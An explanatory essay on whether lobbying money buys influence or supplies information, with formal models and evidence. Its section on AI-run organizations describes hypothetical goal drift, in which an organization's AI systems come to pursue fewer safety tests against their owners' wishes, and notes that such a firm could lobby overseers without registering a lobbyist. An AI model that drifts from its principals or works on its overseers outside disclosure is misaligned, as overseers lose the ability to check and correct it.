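# Does Lobbying Money Supply Information or Buy Influence? The Rival Theories and What They Imply for AI-Run Organizations

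## What lobbying spending is and three accounts of what it pays for

Lobbying is paid or organized contact with officials to affect law, regulation or enforcement. In the United States, companies, trade associations, unions, universities and charities spent about $5.3 billion on federal lobbying in 2025. Scholars have disagreed since the 1960s about what lobbying money pays for. Some think it provides officials with information and skilled labour they would otherwise lack, while others think it buys votes, favours or at least a chance to be heard.

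The American public tends to view lobbying negatively. Bombardini and Trebbi (2019), in *Empirical Models of Lobbying*, a review of the economic research, cite Pew surveys in which 53 percent of respondents called the role of lobbyists and special interests in Washington a "very big problem". The lobbyists' trade association replies that officials cannot make fair decisions without information from a wide range of interested parties. Bombardini and Trebbi warn readers that their review does not answer whether lobbying is good or bad.

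### Lobbying and its neighbours

Money takes a different route in lobbying, campaign contributions, independent election spending and bribery, but discussions of "money in politics" tend to lump them together.

A campaign contribution is money that a donor gives to a candidate, party or political committee for use in an election. Organizations mostly give to candidates through a political action committee, or PAC, which raises money and passes it on within legal limits. Independent election spending pays for advertising and other work for or against a candidate, without coordination with any candidate's campaign. Since the Supreme Court's *Citizens United* decision in 2010, firms have been able to give unlimited sums to "super PACs", which spend independently but may not give to candidates. Bribery is the corrupt purchase of an official act, a crime with its own legal test.

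Lobbying money usually goes on salaries, fees, research and office rent, and never reaches the official. De Figueiredo and Richter (2013), in *Advancing the Empirical Research on Lobbying*, define lobbying as the transfer of information in private meetings between interest groups and politicians or their staff. If money passes to the politician, they treat it as a bribe and leave it to the literature on corruption. This definition partly settles in advance whether lobbying supplies information or buys influence, whereas defining lobbying as contact would leave open what the contact conveys. Bombardini and Trebbi use a broader definition that includes influence through "information or other resources", and give campaign contributions and job opportunities as examples.

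Access is an official's time and attention, which the official can give without agreeing to anything. A senator who meets with a lobbyist for half an hour and then votes against the lobbyist's position has granted only access.

### What a federal lobbying report contains

Most information about American lobbying comes from filings under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995. The Act (text on GovInfo) defines a "lobbying contact" as an oral or written communication to a covered official, on a client's behalf, about legislation, rules, federal programs, contracts or nominations. The broader term "lobbying activities" also covers planning, preparation and research intended for use in such contacts, so the cost of a technical study can be a lobbying expense.

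Under the Act, a lobbyist is someone who makes more than one such contact for a client and spends at least 20 percent of their time for that client on lobbying over a three-month period. According to the U.S. House's *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025), an organization with its own lobbyists currently need not register if it spends $16,000 or less on lobbying in a quarter, and a lobbying firm need not register for a client who pays it $3,500 or less that quarter.

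Registrants file a report every quarter. They list the client, the lobbyists and the total amount of money, choose issues from a fixed list of codes (79 of them in 2019), and give bill numbers and the agencies or chambers of Congress they contacted. They do not have to name the legislators they approached. De Figueiredo and Richter note that researchers must therefore use surveys or spending data to infer who gets lobbied. Registrants also do not attach the documents they sent, summarize what they said, or state whether they offered anything. They and their lobbyists report campaign contributions separately, twice a year.

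Much influence work is never disclosed. Bloomberg Law's *Social Media ‘Unlobbyists’ Sway Powerful But Dodge Disclosure* (2026) lists the main activities that are largely exempt from disclosure: paid grassroots campaigns, public relations, polling, and strategic advice from former lawmakers to clients.

### How much money, and compared with what

The $5.3 billion figure comes from Bloomberg Government's *Top Lobbying Firms* (2026), an annual analysis of the filings. Outside lobbying firms took in $2.84 billion of it, 26 percent more than the year before, and organizations spent the rest on their own lobbyists. Simply adding up the filings would count some money twice, because a company reports its payments to an outside firm as expenses and the firm reports the same money as income. A separate count by OpenSecrets, a group that tracks political money, also put the 2025 total above $5 billion,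 according to The Hilltop (2026), a student newspaper. Using older data, de Figueiredo and Richter found that corporations and trade associations accounted for over 84 percent of interest groups' federal lobbying spending.

Direct contributions are much smaller than lobbying spending. PACs gave federal candidates $212.5 million in 2025, according to the *Statistical Summary of 12-Month Campaign Activity of the 2025-2026 Election Cycle* (2026) from the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which administers campaign finance law. Lobbying spending that year was about 25 times as much. A full two-year cycle is a fairer comparison because 2025 had no general election for Congress. The FEC's *PAC Contributions to Candidates* (2025) puts the total for 2023 and 2024 at $452.8 million, including $152.6 million from corporate PACs. Lobbying over those two years came to about $8.8 billion by Bloomberg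 Government's figures, or roughly 19 times the PAC total.

The gap is much smaller when independent spending is included. De Figueiredo and Richter counted super PACs and similar groups and got a ratio of about five to one for 2012. In the 2023–24 cycle, independent expenditures alone reached $4.4 billion, according to the FEC's *Statistical Summary of 24-Month Campaign Activity of the 2023-2024 Election Cycle* (2025), half of what organizations spent on lobbying in the same period. Some of the $4.4 billion came from wealthy individuals, so it doesn't measure organizations' spending alone.

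The 19-to-1 ratio doesn't by itself show that organizations aren't trying to buy votes, because the law caps what they can give politicians. A typical PAC may give a candidate no more than $5,000 per election, while a company may spend as much as it likes on lobbying. Whether a firm wanted to buy influence or inform Congress, it would reach the cap quickly and spend the rest of its budget on lobbyists.

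The growth in 2025 is just as hard to interpret. Bloomberg Government's reporters attribute it to President Trump's tariffs and to personal connections. Companies went to Washington to explain how the tariffs would affect them, and filings on trade rose 42 percent. Checkmate Government Relations, whose managing partner is a hunting companion of the president's son, increased its federal lobbying revenue from about $70,000 to more than $22 million in a year. Its clients were probably paying both for access and for someone who understood how an unpredictable White House makes decisions.

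### One filing, three stories

A made-up case helps to separate the theories. A manufacturer faces a bill that would tighten safety testing for its products. In one quarter, it spends $2 million on lobbying, all of it on that bill. Its lobbyists send the committee in charge a draft amendment that would phase in the new tests over five years. They also send a technical study of what each test would cost and which faults it would catch. A committee member offers the amendment, and it passes.

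Two million dollars is a lot to spend lobbying on a single bill, but not absurd. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reports that the AI company Anthropic spent nearly that much across several issues in the second quarter of 2026.

According to the exchange theory, groups give officials money or other benefits and receive votes, effort or policy in return. On this account, the member offered the amendment because of something the manufacturer gave or might give, such as a PAC contribution, help with fundraising or the prospect of a job after Congress. The study then serves mainly to justify the amendment in public. The most explicit form of exchange is a quid pro quo, a benefit in return for a specific official act, but an exchange can also rest on an unstated understanding. Bombardini and Trebbi trace the dominance of this approach in economics to models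 that Gene Grossman and Elhanan Helpman published in the 1990s. In the simple version, the firm and the politician know the same things, so the firm has no information to supply. The theory needs a way for the benefit to reach the member, since the $2 million itself went to lobbyists and engineers.

According to the persuasion theory, lobbyists change what officials do by changing what they believe. On this account, the member did not know what the tests would cost, read the study, and was persuaded to support a phase-in. The manufacturer knows more than the member but also wants a particular answer, so the member has to judge how far to trust it. Bombardini and Trebbi describe this kind of approach as the usual one in political science and sociology. De Figueiredo and Richter count threats and commitments as information, alongside statistics and forecasts, and think politicians most want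 to learn how a position will affect their re-election, promotion and policy goals. A lobbyist who tells a member that local employers will back an opponent over this bill is conveying a fact but also applying pressure, so a defender of the exchange theory could fairly claim it as an example.

The subsidy theory, which Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff set out in 2006, is the view that lobbyists give information and labour to allies, meaning officials who already want progress on the group's issue, so that those officials can do more about it. In the example, the member had favoured a phase-in all along but had a small staff, a crowded calendar and no engineers. The draft and the study made it possible to act. Nobody bought the member's vote or changed the member's opinion of the bill. De Figueiredo and Richter contrast this with the work of David Austen-Smith and John Wright, in which lobbyists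 approach undecided legislators to win them over and allies to keep the other side from doing the same. In the research they review, scholars broadly agree that groups lobby allies and undecided legislators and leave staunch opponents alone, but disagree about whether allies or undecided legislators are the main target, and why anyone would lobby an ally.

Persuasion and subsidy can together be called the informational reading of lobbying, as opposed to the exchange theory. Subsidy is closer to exchange than it looks, because a finished amendment is valuable to a busy legislator, just as a contribution is. The difference is whether the legislator did something in return that they would not otherwise have wanted to do.

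The manufacturer's quarterly report lists the company's name, $2 million, an issue code, a bill number, the chamber the lobbyists contacted and the lobbyists' names. These entries would be the same under all three accounts. To tell the accounts apart, an investigator would need to know which member received the documents, what that member thought beforehand, whether the study was accurate, and what else the two sides exchanged.

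The separate contribution report is of limited help. A $5,000 PAC cheque to the member who offered the amendment would fit the exchange theory, but companies also give to politicians who already agree with them. Disclosure is weakest for the conduct that the subsidy theory predicts. If the committee's staff had asked the manufacturer for specific cost figures, a written answer would not have been a lobbying contact under the Act, and it would have counted as lobbying activity only if it supported other contacts that did qualify. If the manufacturer had instead wanted to block the bill, success would have left the law unchanged. Bombardini and Trebbi stress that much lobbying aims to block a change, which leaves no visible result to measure.

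Bombardini and Trebbi also caution against comparing the theories by counting studies. They argue that economists have published more tests of exchange models than of informational ones because researchers can find records of payments but can rarely observe what an official needed to know or what a lobbyist told the official.

### The case of an AI-run organization

The dispute also bears on lobbying directed by AI systems rather than people. An AI-run organization is one in which AI systems make most of the operating decisions, including political ones such as which bills to follow, whom to approach and what to send. An overseer is a legislator, regulator or auditor with authority over the organization that is lobbying. Drift is a growing gap between what an AI-run organization pursues and what the people it answers to want. If the manufacturer's owners want safe products at a reasonable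 profit, and the systems that run the company come to pursue fewer safety tests as an end in itself, the company has drifted, even if no one inside it has broken the law or lied.

Disclosure would probably give less warning about an AI-run manufacturer than about an ordinary company. The Act's definition of a lobbyist covers individuals and depends on the share of their time they spend lobbying. On a plain reading, an AI-run manufacturer could send the committee a steady flow of drafts and studies while none of its few human employees spent close to 20 percent of their time lobbying, and it might then have no lobbyist to register.

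Whether heavy political engagement that is rich in expertise counts for or against such an organization depends on which theory is right. Under the persuasion theory, it also depends on whether the overseers can check what they receive, because accurate studies would make them better at their job and slanted ones would make them worse. Under the exchange theory, free expert help is itself a benefit, and an overseer who relies on it risks losing it by being strict. The subsidy theory raises a less obvious worry, that the help would go mostly to overseers who already favour what the organization wants and would make them more effective than their colleagues, without bribing or misleading anyone. In each case, the committee would be judging the manufacturer partly on a study written by the manufacturer's own AI systems.

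## From lobbyists as helpers to lobbying as the purchase of policy, 1963 to the 1990s

Scholars who studied Washington lobbyists in the early 1960s mostly concluded that they were weak. Raymond Bauer, Ithiel de Sola Pool and Lewis Dexter published the best-known study, on business and American trade policy, in 1963. As Hall and Deardorff recount in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (2006), the three found that lobbyists spent the most effort on legislators who already supported them, and worked as "service bureaus" or extra hands for those legislators' staff. Lester Milbrath, whose study came out the same year, agreed that groups brought information to Congress, but thought that "most members of Congress hear what they want to hear" because they filter it through their existing opinions.

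Bauer, Pool and Dexter concluded that lobbyists' reputation for persuasion was more propaganda than fact. This reassured pluralists, who saw American politics as a contest among many groups, none of which could dominate. But it didn't explain why organizations paid experienced people well to visit friendly legislators. Hall and Deardorff later used the same findings to argue that a lobby's power lies in helping its allies.

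Within a decade, several critics had rejected this reassuring view. The political scientist Grant McConnell accepted in 1966 that almost any determined group could get a share of power, but pointed out that some groups made far more of it than others. The economist Gordon Tullock argued in 1967 that whatever firms spend competing for government favours is a loss to society on top of the harm from the favours themselves, since the spending produces nothing. George Stigler, another economist, argued in 1971 that industries actively seek regulation because only a government can give them subsidies, tariffs and barriers against new competitors, and that politicians supply it in return for votes and money.

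Bauer, Pool and Dexter asked in 1963 whether lobbyists changed anyone's mind, while critics such as Stigler asked who ended up better off. A tariff that costs each household a few dollars and brings a few producers millions can pass without any lobbyist persuading anyone. So lobbyists' employers may be powerful even if the lobbyists themselves are poor persuaders.

Economists took some time to model how the purchase of a policy would work. Grossman and Helpman (1995), in *Trade Wars and Trade Talks*, describe two earlier attempts. In the model of Stephen Magee, William Brock and Leslie Young, parties announce their trade policies, and lobbies then give money only to help their favourite win. Economists who built on Stigler's work described a sitting government that weighs the support it gains from favoured industries against the support it loses among voters, but they left out what the lobbies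 do. Grossman and Helpman combined the two approaches in a model where lobbies offer money to a sitting government to change its policy.

### How a policy gets a price

The model first appeared in *Protection for Sale* (Grossman and Helpman 1992), a working paper that became a journal article in 1994. It concerns a country's tariffs and export subsidies. Everyone in the country can earn wages, and some people also own something that is useful in only one industry, such as steelmaking equipment. A tariff on steel raises the domestic price, so the owners earn more and buyers pay more. The owners in some industries have formed a lobby, while those in other industries can only vote.

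Each lobby begins by offering the government a contribution schedule, which lists how much it will give for each policy, such as one sum for a 10 percent tariff, a larger sum for 20 percent, and nothing for free trade. It picks the schedule that will leave its members best off after paying, given what the other lobbies are offering. The government considers all the schedules and sets its tariffs and subsidies, and each lobby then pays what it promised for the chosen policy. Grossman and Helpman assume only that the government knows how its treatment of each group will affect what that group gives. They don't suppose that anyone signs these schedules or announces them very often.

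The government chooses the policy that makes the following sum, G, as large as possible:

G = C + aW

C is the total of all contributions. W is the welfare of everyone, including lobby members, before subtracting contributions. The weight a is how much the government values a dollar of public welfare compared with a dollar of contributions. If a is zero, the government cares only about contributions. Politicians want contributions because the money pays for advertising and sometimes makes them richer. They care about public welfare because voters who are doing well are more likely to re-elect them.

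Suppose a single lobby wants a tariff that is worth 100 to its members and lowers total welfare by 50. Since the total includes the lobby's own gain of 100, everyone else must lose 150. Granting the tariff reduces aW by 50a, so the government will refuse unless the lobby pays at least 50a. The lobby won't pay more than 100, so a deal is possible only if a is at most 2. If a is 1, the lobby can pay 50 and keep 50. If a is 2, it has to pay its entire gain. If a is 3, it would have to pay 150, so it makes no deal.

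A lobby with no rivals pays the minimum. If another lobby offers 20 to block the tariff, the first has to pay 50a plus 20.

*What Governments Maximize and Why* (Gawande, Krishna and Olarreaga, 2009) explains that the lobby's offer leads the government to give the lobby's members extra weight, counting a dollar for them as 1 + *a* and a dollar for everyone else as *a*. In the example, the tariff scores 100(1 + *a*) for the lobby's members and −150*a* for everyone else, for a total of 100 − 50*a*, which gives the same condition as before.

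Goldberg and Maggi (1999), who tested the model in a paper also titled *Protection for Sale*, note that the government would choose free trade if every industry had a lobby and every citizen belonged to one. Everyone's dollar would count for 1 + a, and the lobbies' offers would cancel out. In this version of the exchange theory, contributions distort policy because some people have a lobby and others don't, while the payments themselves only move money from lobbies to politicians.

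### Why estimates of the weight on welfare surprised economists

Nobody can look inside a government and read off a. The attraction of the model was that economists could work it out from trade barriers. Gawande and colleagues use a simple version in which every industry has a lobby, but the lobbies' members make up a negligible share of the population. The tariff rate t in each industry is then given by:

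t / (1 + t) = (1/a) × (X/M) / e

X is the industry's domestic output, M is imports, and e is the import elasticity, which measures how strongly imports respond to price. Tariffs are higher where output is large compared with imports, because producers have more to gain and the country has less to lose. They are lower where imports respond strongly to price, because a tariff then does more damage. An industry with twice as much output as imports and an elasticity of 2 would have a tariff of 100 percent if a were 2, and 4 percent if a were 26.

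Goldberg and Maggi applied a fuller version of the model to American trade barriers other than tariffs, using data on 107 industries for 1983. The pattern of protection broadly fitted the model. Protection rose with the share of imports among industries without a lobby, as the model predicts. The model also predicts that protection falls with the share of imports among organized industries, but this effect was too weak to be statistically significant. Adding other plausible causes of protection, such as unionization and industry concentration, did not significantly improve the fit.

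They then estimated that the government put a weight of about 0.98 on public welfare and 0.02 on contributions, so a, the ratio of the two, was roughly 49. At that value, the lobby in the example would have to pay 2,450 for a tariff worth 100. Goldberg and Maggi called the result surprising. Economists had built the model to explain how industries buy protection, and the estimates implied that the government sold hardly any. They attributed the result to the United States being fairly open to trade. Their measure of how much of an industry's trade the barriers covered averaged 0.13 out of a possible 1, and the model can only produce barriers that low if the government cares a great deal about welfare. They could still reject the hypothesis that the government cared only about welfare.

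Later estimates were lower but still high for rich countries. Gawande and colleagues used tariffs from 1988 to 2000 to estimate *a* for 54 countries, and got 26 for the United States, 38 for Japan, 1.3 for Mexico and 0.06 for Nepal. They note that earlier studies had routinely found values above 50 for the United States, Australia and Turkey. Their ranking of countries correlates reasonably well (0.67) with Transparency International's index of perceived corruption, which suggests that *a* measures something real. They also found that governments put more weight on welfare where more of the population is informed, and less where campaign advertising sways voters more. Both results fit a theory in which politicians want money mainly to win over people who aren't paying attention.

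There are two good reasons not to rely too heavily on these numbers. One is that a quite different process could produce them. In *Protection for Sale or Surge Protection?*, Imai, Katayama and Krishna (2006) simulated a simpler world in which the government protects organized industries when imports suddenly surge. When they ran the standard test on the simulated data, the estimates seemed to support Grossman and Helpman, so passing that test is weak evidence for the theory.

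Almost none of this evidence concerns payments. Goldberg and Maggi used contribution records to decide which industries counted as organized, then estimated *a*, the weight the government puts on public welfare relative to contributions, from the trade barriers. They point out that the model makes no simple prediction about how much each lobby gives. The most famous test of the exchange theory therefore did not measure whether lobbies paid anything close to the price the theory requires.

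### Bargains that no court will enforce

Grossman and Helpman assume that lobbies always pay what they promise, but real lobbies might not. Suppose that a is 1 in the example, and that the lobby and the government agree on a price of 70. If the lobby pays first, the politicians can take the money and leave trade free, and if the politicians act first, the lobby can keep its 70. Neither side can sue over a broken promise, because no court will enforce the sale of a law, and an explicit agreement could be a crime. If both sides foresee this, they may never make a deal. Hall and Deardorff call this the central theoretical difficulty for exchange theories and describe three responses to it.

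James Snyder argued in 1992 that groups invest in politicians over the long term. A legislator who cheats a donor loses years of future contributions, and a donor who cheats gets a reputation for it. This works as long as continuing the relationship is worth more to each side than cheating today, so it should work badly for a legislator who is about to retire. Nolan McCarty and Lawrence Rothenberg were more pessimistic, arguing in 1996 that short-term temptations undermine each side's ability to commit to a long alliance. Thomas Stratmann proposed in 1998 that groups get around the problem by giving some money shortly before a vote and more soon after, once they have seen how the legislator voted.

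Großer, Reuben and Tymula (2013), in *Political Quid Pro Quo Agreements*, tested the idea of repeat dealing in a laboratory, with 217 students playing for money. They set up groups of four voters and two candidates. One rich voter started with 130 points, and the other three had 10 each. Each candidate proposed a tax between 0 and 100 percent that would move income from the rich voter to the poor ones. At 100 percent, all four voters would end up with 40 points. The rich voter could first give points to either or both candidates. Everyone in the group could see these transfers, but the players couldn't talk or make binding promises, and a candidate who took the points owed nothing in return. The election winner got a 20-point bonus.

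These rules made a deal hard to reach. The three poor voters had a majority, so a candidate who proposed a low tax would normally lose to one who proposed a higher tax. The rich voter therefore needed both candidates to propose a low tax, but either could win by breaking the deal and proposing a higher one.

Some students met new partners in each of 15 rounds, so every round was close to a one-off encounter. Rich voters in these groups tried to buy lower taxes, giving each candidate about 8 points a round on average. The winning tax still averaged 98 percent, the same as when Großer and colleagues did not allow transfers, and the rich voters finished with 26 points a round instead of 40.

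When the same six people stayed together for all 15 rounds, however, deals emerged in 7 of the 17 societies, or 41 percent. In those seven, the average winning tax ranged from 33 to 84 percent. The poor voters earned 31 points a round instead of 40, the rich voters earned 43, and the candidates earned about 47 each instead of 35, so the candidates kept most of the profit. In the other ten, taxes stayed above 90 percent.

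Rich voters gave each candidate an average of over 5 points a round in the societies that reached deals, and under 5 in the others. But Großer and colleagues found no significant difference between the two groups in how readily rich voters rewarded lower taxes with larger transfers. The candidates' behavior toward each other better explains why some societies reached deals. Where deals formed, a candidate who saw the other propose a lower tax tended to lower their own in the next round. Candidates also responded less to transfers as the last round approached, which suggests that many of them were cooperating for the sake of future payments, as one would expect from Snyder's argument.

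The experiment is good evidence that a quid pro quo can last without a contract or even a conversation if the parties expect to meet again. Lobbyists meet that condition, since they deal with the same legislators and staff for years. The experiment is much weaker evidence of how often such deals happen in Congress. Großer and colleagues left out everything a lobbyist might offer besides money, and the candidates kept that money as personal income. A campaign contribution is worth less to a politician than personal income. Even with only one donor and transfers that everyone could see, most of the long-lived societies failed to make a deal.

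### Suspiciously cheap policy

If groups do buy policy with contributions, they seem to pay very little for it. Stratmann studied when agricultural PACs gave money around votes on two farm bills. As his answer to the enforcement problem implies, farm groups gave shortly before key votes and gave selectively afterwards. According to his results, as Hall and Deardorff report them, farm PACs bought votes by raising their contributions by $180 during the debate on the 1985 bill and by $130 during the debate on the 1990 bill. Hall and Deardorff remark that at these prices legislators were practically giving their votes away.

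Hall and Deardorff note that the typical PAC contribution has consistently been well under $1,000, far below the legal limit, so most PACs could have offered more and chose not to. A legislator receives thousands of these contributions in each election cycle, and it is hard to believe that any one of them decides a vote.

Tullock had noticed in 1972 that groups spend very little on politics compared with what government policy is worth to them, which economists now call Tullock's puzzle. Bombardini and Trebbi illustrate it with American farm subsidies. In 2000 these came to $22 billion, while the industry's PACs gave less than $3.7 million in that electoral cycle. That is about $6,000 in subsidies for every dollar of contributions. If contributions really earned such returns, other groups would start contributing and bid up the price.

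The comparison is somewhat unfair because it assumes the contributions bought the whole $22 billion, although Congress would probably have subsidized farmers to some extent without them. The figure that matters is how much extra subsidy an extra dollar brings, which can't be found by dividing one total by the other. Still, even if contributions accounted for only a hundredth of the subsidies, the return would be $60 on the dollar.

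Tullock's puzzle is also very hard to reconcile with the estimates of a. Most of a subsidy is a transfer from taxpayers to farmers, and only part of it is a loss to the country as a whole. Even if that loss was only 1 percent of the $22 billion, or $220 million, farm groups should have had to pay at least $5.7 billion if a was 26. If the $3.7 million they gave was the full price, a was below 0.02, lower than the estimate for any of the 54 countries. A government might care more about welfare when it sets tariffs than when it pays farmers, but hardly a thousand times more, so something is wrong with the idea that contributions are the price.

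One possible answer is that contributions are only one of several things that groups offer politicians. Bombardini and Trebbi (2007), in *Votes or Money?*, argue that groups can also offer votes. They found that an interest group's contributions to a legislator first rise with its share of the legislator's voters and then fall. A group with few voters has little at stake in the district, and a group with very many doesn't need to give money, because the legislator would risk too many votes by ignoring it. Their later review puts the turning point at about 18,000 employees of an industry in a congressional district.

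From this pattern they estimated that a vote is worth between $200 and $400 in contributions. In 2000 there were about 4 million farmers and other voters with ties to agribusiness. Counting their votes at $400 each adds $1.6 billion to the farm lobby's total payment and lowers its return per dollar from $6,000 to $13.70, which is still very good but no longer absurd.

The calculation depends on counting all 4 million votes as part of the payment. If half of those people would have voted the same way regardless of the subsidies, the return doubles to about $27. A legislator who supports farm subsidies because many constituents farm is also doing roughly what voters elect legislators to do. If the exchange theory is defended by calling this an exchange, it covers ordinary representation as well as the purchase of favours, and evidence for it no longer shows that money buys policy.

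Other scholars reject the idea that contributions buy policy. Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder argued in 2003 that people give to campaigns mainly to take part in politics, and found that PAC money has little or no effect on how legislators vote. Großer and colleagues object that studies of final votes miss the committees, where members write and negotiate bills and where a favour is easier to hide. Neither side could settle the matter in the 1990s, and researchers have since looked for vote-buying with better data.

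Hall and Deardorff raise a further difficulty, which adding more kinds of payment doesn't remove. Think tanks and advocacy groups such as the Cato Institute and the Center for Science in the Public Interest lobby Congress regularly. Few have a PAC, and many lack a large membership that could threaten a legislator at the polls. Legislators' offices nonetheless invite them to testify, give them considerable access and sometimes seek them out. These groups mostly have information to offer.

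## Lobbying as persuasion: how a biased source can inform or mislead, from the 1980s on

Officials know that lobbyists want something from them. If a manufacturer tells a senator that new safety tests would cost its industry $400 million, the senator knows that the manufacturer wants her to believe the cost is high whether or not it is. The persuasion theory therefore has to explain why officials listen to lobbyists at all.

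Lobbyists know things officials need to know, about politics as well as engineering. As Hall and Deardorff recount, the political scientist John Mark Hansen argued in 1991 that legislators are often unsure which positions will help them get re-elected. A group that knows their voters better can persuade them that its own position is the safe one. But a lobbyist can exaggerate about voters as easily as about costs. From the 1980s on, economists and political scientists used game theory to work out how much a sensible official could learn from someone with an obvious reason to mislead.

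### Talk that costs nothing

Economists call a statement cheap talk if it takes no money or effort to make and the listener can't check it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) set out the standard model, in which a better-informed sender advises a receiver, who then makes a decision that affects them both.

Suppose a committee is deciding how long to give manufacturers before new safety tests apply. The best length for the public could be anything from 0 to 10 years. A manufacturer advising the committee knows the best length, but the committee considers every length equally likely. The committee wants the best length, while the manufacturer always wants one year more, and each considers a period that is too long as bad as one that is too short by the same amount. If the committee believed the manufacturer's exact figures, the manufacturer would add a year to each.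 The committee would learn to subtract a year, the manufacturer would then add two, and soon the committee could learn nothing from the figures.

The committee can still believe a vaguer statement. Suppose the manufacturer says only whether the best length is below or above 3 years. If it says "below", the committee picks the middle of that range, 1.5 years, and if it says "above", the committee picks 6.5. When the best length is exactly 3 years, the manufacturer wants 4, which is equally far from 1.5 and 6.5. When the best length is shorter, the manufacturer prefers 1.5, and when the best length is longer, it prefers 6.5, so it has no reason to lie.

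Sobel and Crawford proved that, under standard assumptions, the sender always reveals only which range the truth lies in. They also showed, under further assumptions, that the receiver does better when the two sides' aims are closer. In the example, the manufacturer could credibly distinguish three ranges if it wanted only half a year more than the committee did, but could say nothing the committee should believe if it wanted two and a half years more.

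The vagueness hurts the manufacturer too. If it could bind itself to give the exact figure, the committee's choice would always be within a year of what the manufacturer wanted. Instead, the committee has to guess from a range up to seven years wide. Lobbyists therefore have a reason to talk to officials who mostly agree with them, since those officials can believe more of what they hear. This only partly explains why lobbyists talk to such officials, because an official who already agrees may not need the information to decide how to vote.

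### Spending as evidence

Spending money may let a lobby prove a claim when its word alone isn't enough. Jan Potters and Frans van Winden modelled this in 1992 using the idea of costly signalling, in which an action can reveal what someone knows if it would be too expensive for anyone with different information.

Suppose that passing a bill is worth 100 to a lobby if the bill is good for the public, and 40 if it is bad. The lobby knows which it is, but the official doesn't. If a visible lobbying campaign costs 60, a lobby with a good bill gains 40 by running one and winning, while a lobby with a bad bill would lose 20 even if it won. An official who sees the campaign can therefore conclude that the bill is good without reading the lobby's material. Any cost between 40 and 100 works the same way. A campaign costing 5 wouldn't show that the bill is good, because a lobby with a bad bill would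 also pay 5 to gain 40.

This is quite different from the exchange theory, although in both a lobby spends money and gets its bill. Here the official receives none of the 60 and passes the bill because of what the spending reveals. A payment for a hearing, such as a contribution that helps a lobbyist get a meeting, could also be such a signal.

The argument depends on the assumption that the lobby gains more from good bills than from bad ones. If the bill were worth 100 to the lobby either way, no level of spending could separate good bills from bad. If it were worth 40 when good and 100 when bad, a campaign costing 60 would be evidence against it. This is a realistic worry with safety rules, because the manufacturer with the most to gain from weaker testing may be the one with the most faults to hide. In that case, heavy spending shows how much the manufacturer wants the bill, but gives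 the committee no reason to think the bill serves the public.

Even when the assumption holds, the signal can be incomplete. Weinreb and Ricart-Huguet (2014), in *A correction to Potters and van Winden (1992)*, proved that the original paper had missed a possible outcome in which the group's behaviour reveals the truth only some of the time. This outcome arises when the cost is in the middle range and the official already leans towards the group's policy. To extend the example, suppose that 70 of every 100 bills are good, and that the official passes any bill at least as likely to be good as bad. The lobbies behind 40 of the good bills run campaigns, while those behind the other 30 good bills and all 30 bad bills save their money. A campaign still proves that a bill is good, but a bill without one is now equally likely to be good or bad. The official passes 40 percent of the bills without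 campaigns. A lobby with a good bill therefore makes 40 on average whether it spends or not, so it is content to do either.

Lobbies usually also choose how much to spend. In the phase-in example, the committee could believe an exact figure if the manufacturer had to back each extra year it claimed with enough visible spending to remove the temptation to exaggerate. The further apart the two sides' aims, the more the manufacturer would have to spend per extra year. On this account, a group has to spend more to convince an opponent than a friend, so a large lobbying bill may be a sign of distrust.

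These models work only if officials can see the spending. American lobbyists' quarterly filings don't break it down by bill, so a legislator would have to judge the effort behind each bill from the meetings, studies and advertising she can see. Researchers have also done little to test whether lobbies behave as the models predict. *Endogenous Cost Lobbying*, which attempts such a test, notes that direct tests of the theory have lagged behind other empirical work on informational lobbying.

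### Visiting friends to keep rivals from winning them over

Austen-Smith and Wright (1994), in *Counteractive Lobbying*, argued that groups lobby their allies to stop rivals from winning those allies over. If a consumer group is about to show the manufacturer's ally on the committee evidence that a long phase-in would cause injuries, the manufacturer has good reason to present its own evidence to that member. The manufacturer would be lobbying its own supporter, but the purpose would still be persuasion.

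This explanation works only if a rival group has something to say and lobbies the ally or is likely to, and if the ally is open to changing position. If nobody opposes the manufacturer, it has no reason to lobby its supporters. Hall and Deardorff point out that the formal model also implies that neither side will lobby legislators who are very unlikely to change their minds. Lobbying should be heaviest where a legislator is about equally likely to go either way. A group should lobby its weak allies, but no more than its weak opponents and less than undecided legislators.

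Hall and Deardorff argue that the theory of counteractive lobbying does not fit the evidence. Several studies they cite found that lobbyists concentrate on their allies and seldom approach undecided legislators. If those studies are right, the theory can explain why a group lobbies a wavering ally, but not why it spends so much of its time with its firmest ones.

They raise another objection that applies to persuasion models generally. Legislators already get advice from committee reports, party whips, colleagues, the White House, polls and local contacts. A legislator who only has to vote yes or no may have enough information before any lobbyist arrives, so it is unclear why lobbyists supply long analyses and detailed testimony, or why legislators want them. A defender of persuasion models could reply that many of these sources are vague about technical questions, such as which faults a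 safety test would catch. But a legislator who wants a long technical analysis probably wants it for more than deciding how to vote.

### A study that informs without helping

Lobbying that gives officials only true information doesn't necessarily help them decide well. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows why, using the example of a prosecutor trying to persuade a judge. The prosecutor can choose which forensic tests to run and which questions to ask an expert witness, but must report the full results truthfully.

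Their numbers work equally well for a regulator deciding whether to approve a product. The regulator initially thinks the product has a 30 percent chance of being safe. She will approve it if the evidence raises this to at least 50 percent, because she considers approving an unsafe product and rejecting a safe one equally bad. Without a study, she rejects the product and has a 70 percent chance of being right. The manufacturer's lobby wants approval whether or not the product is safe. It can commission any study it likes but has to publish the full result.

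Imagine 100 such products, 30 of them safe. A perfect study would pass the 30 safe products and fail the other 70, so the regulator would never make a mistake, and the lobby would win 30 approvals. The lobby can do better with a study that passes all 30 safe products and 30 of the unsafe ones. Such a study might be too short to reveal faults that develop slowly. Half of the 60 products that pass are safe, so a product that passes has a 0.5 probability of being safe. That is just enough for the regulator to approve it, so she approves all 60.

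The study raises the lobby's approval rate from zero to 60 percent. The regulator is right about the 30 safe products she approves and the 40 unsafe products she rejects. She therefore makes 70 correct decisions out of 100, the same as without the study, so the lobby gets all the benefit of the information.

The regulator knows that the lobby designed the study to win as many approvals as possible, and she correctly allows for that. Ignoring the study would leave her no better off. But instead of keeping 30 safe products off the market, as she did without the study, she now lets 30 unsafe ones on. She counts these mistakes as equally bad, but people who use the products might not.

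In Crawford and Sobel's model, communication improves when the sender's and receiver's aims are closer. Kamenica and Gentzkow found that closer aims can make communication worse when the sender chooses what to investigate. A more lenient regulator, who approves any product at least 40% likely to be safe, would get a worse study, one that passed 45 of the unsafe products. If the regulator instead required 75%, the lobby's study could pass only 10 unsafe products, and 90 of the 100 decisions would be correct.

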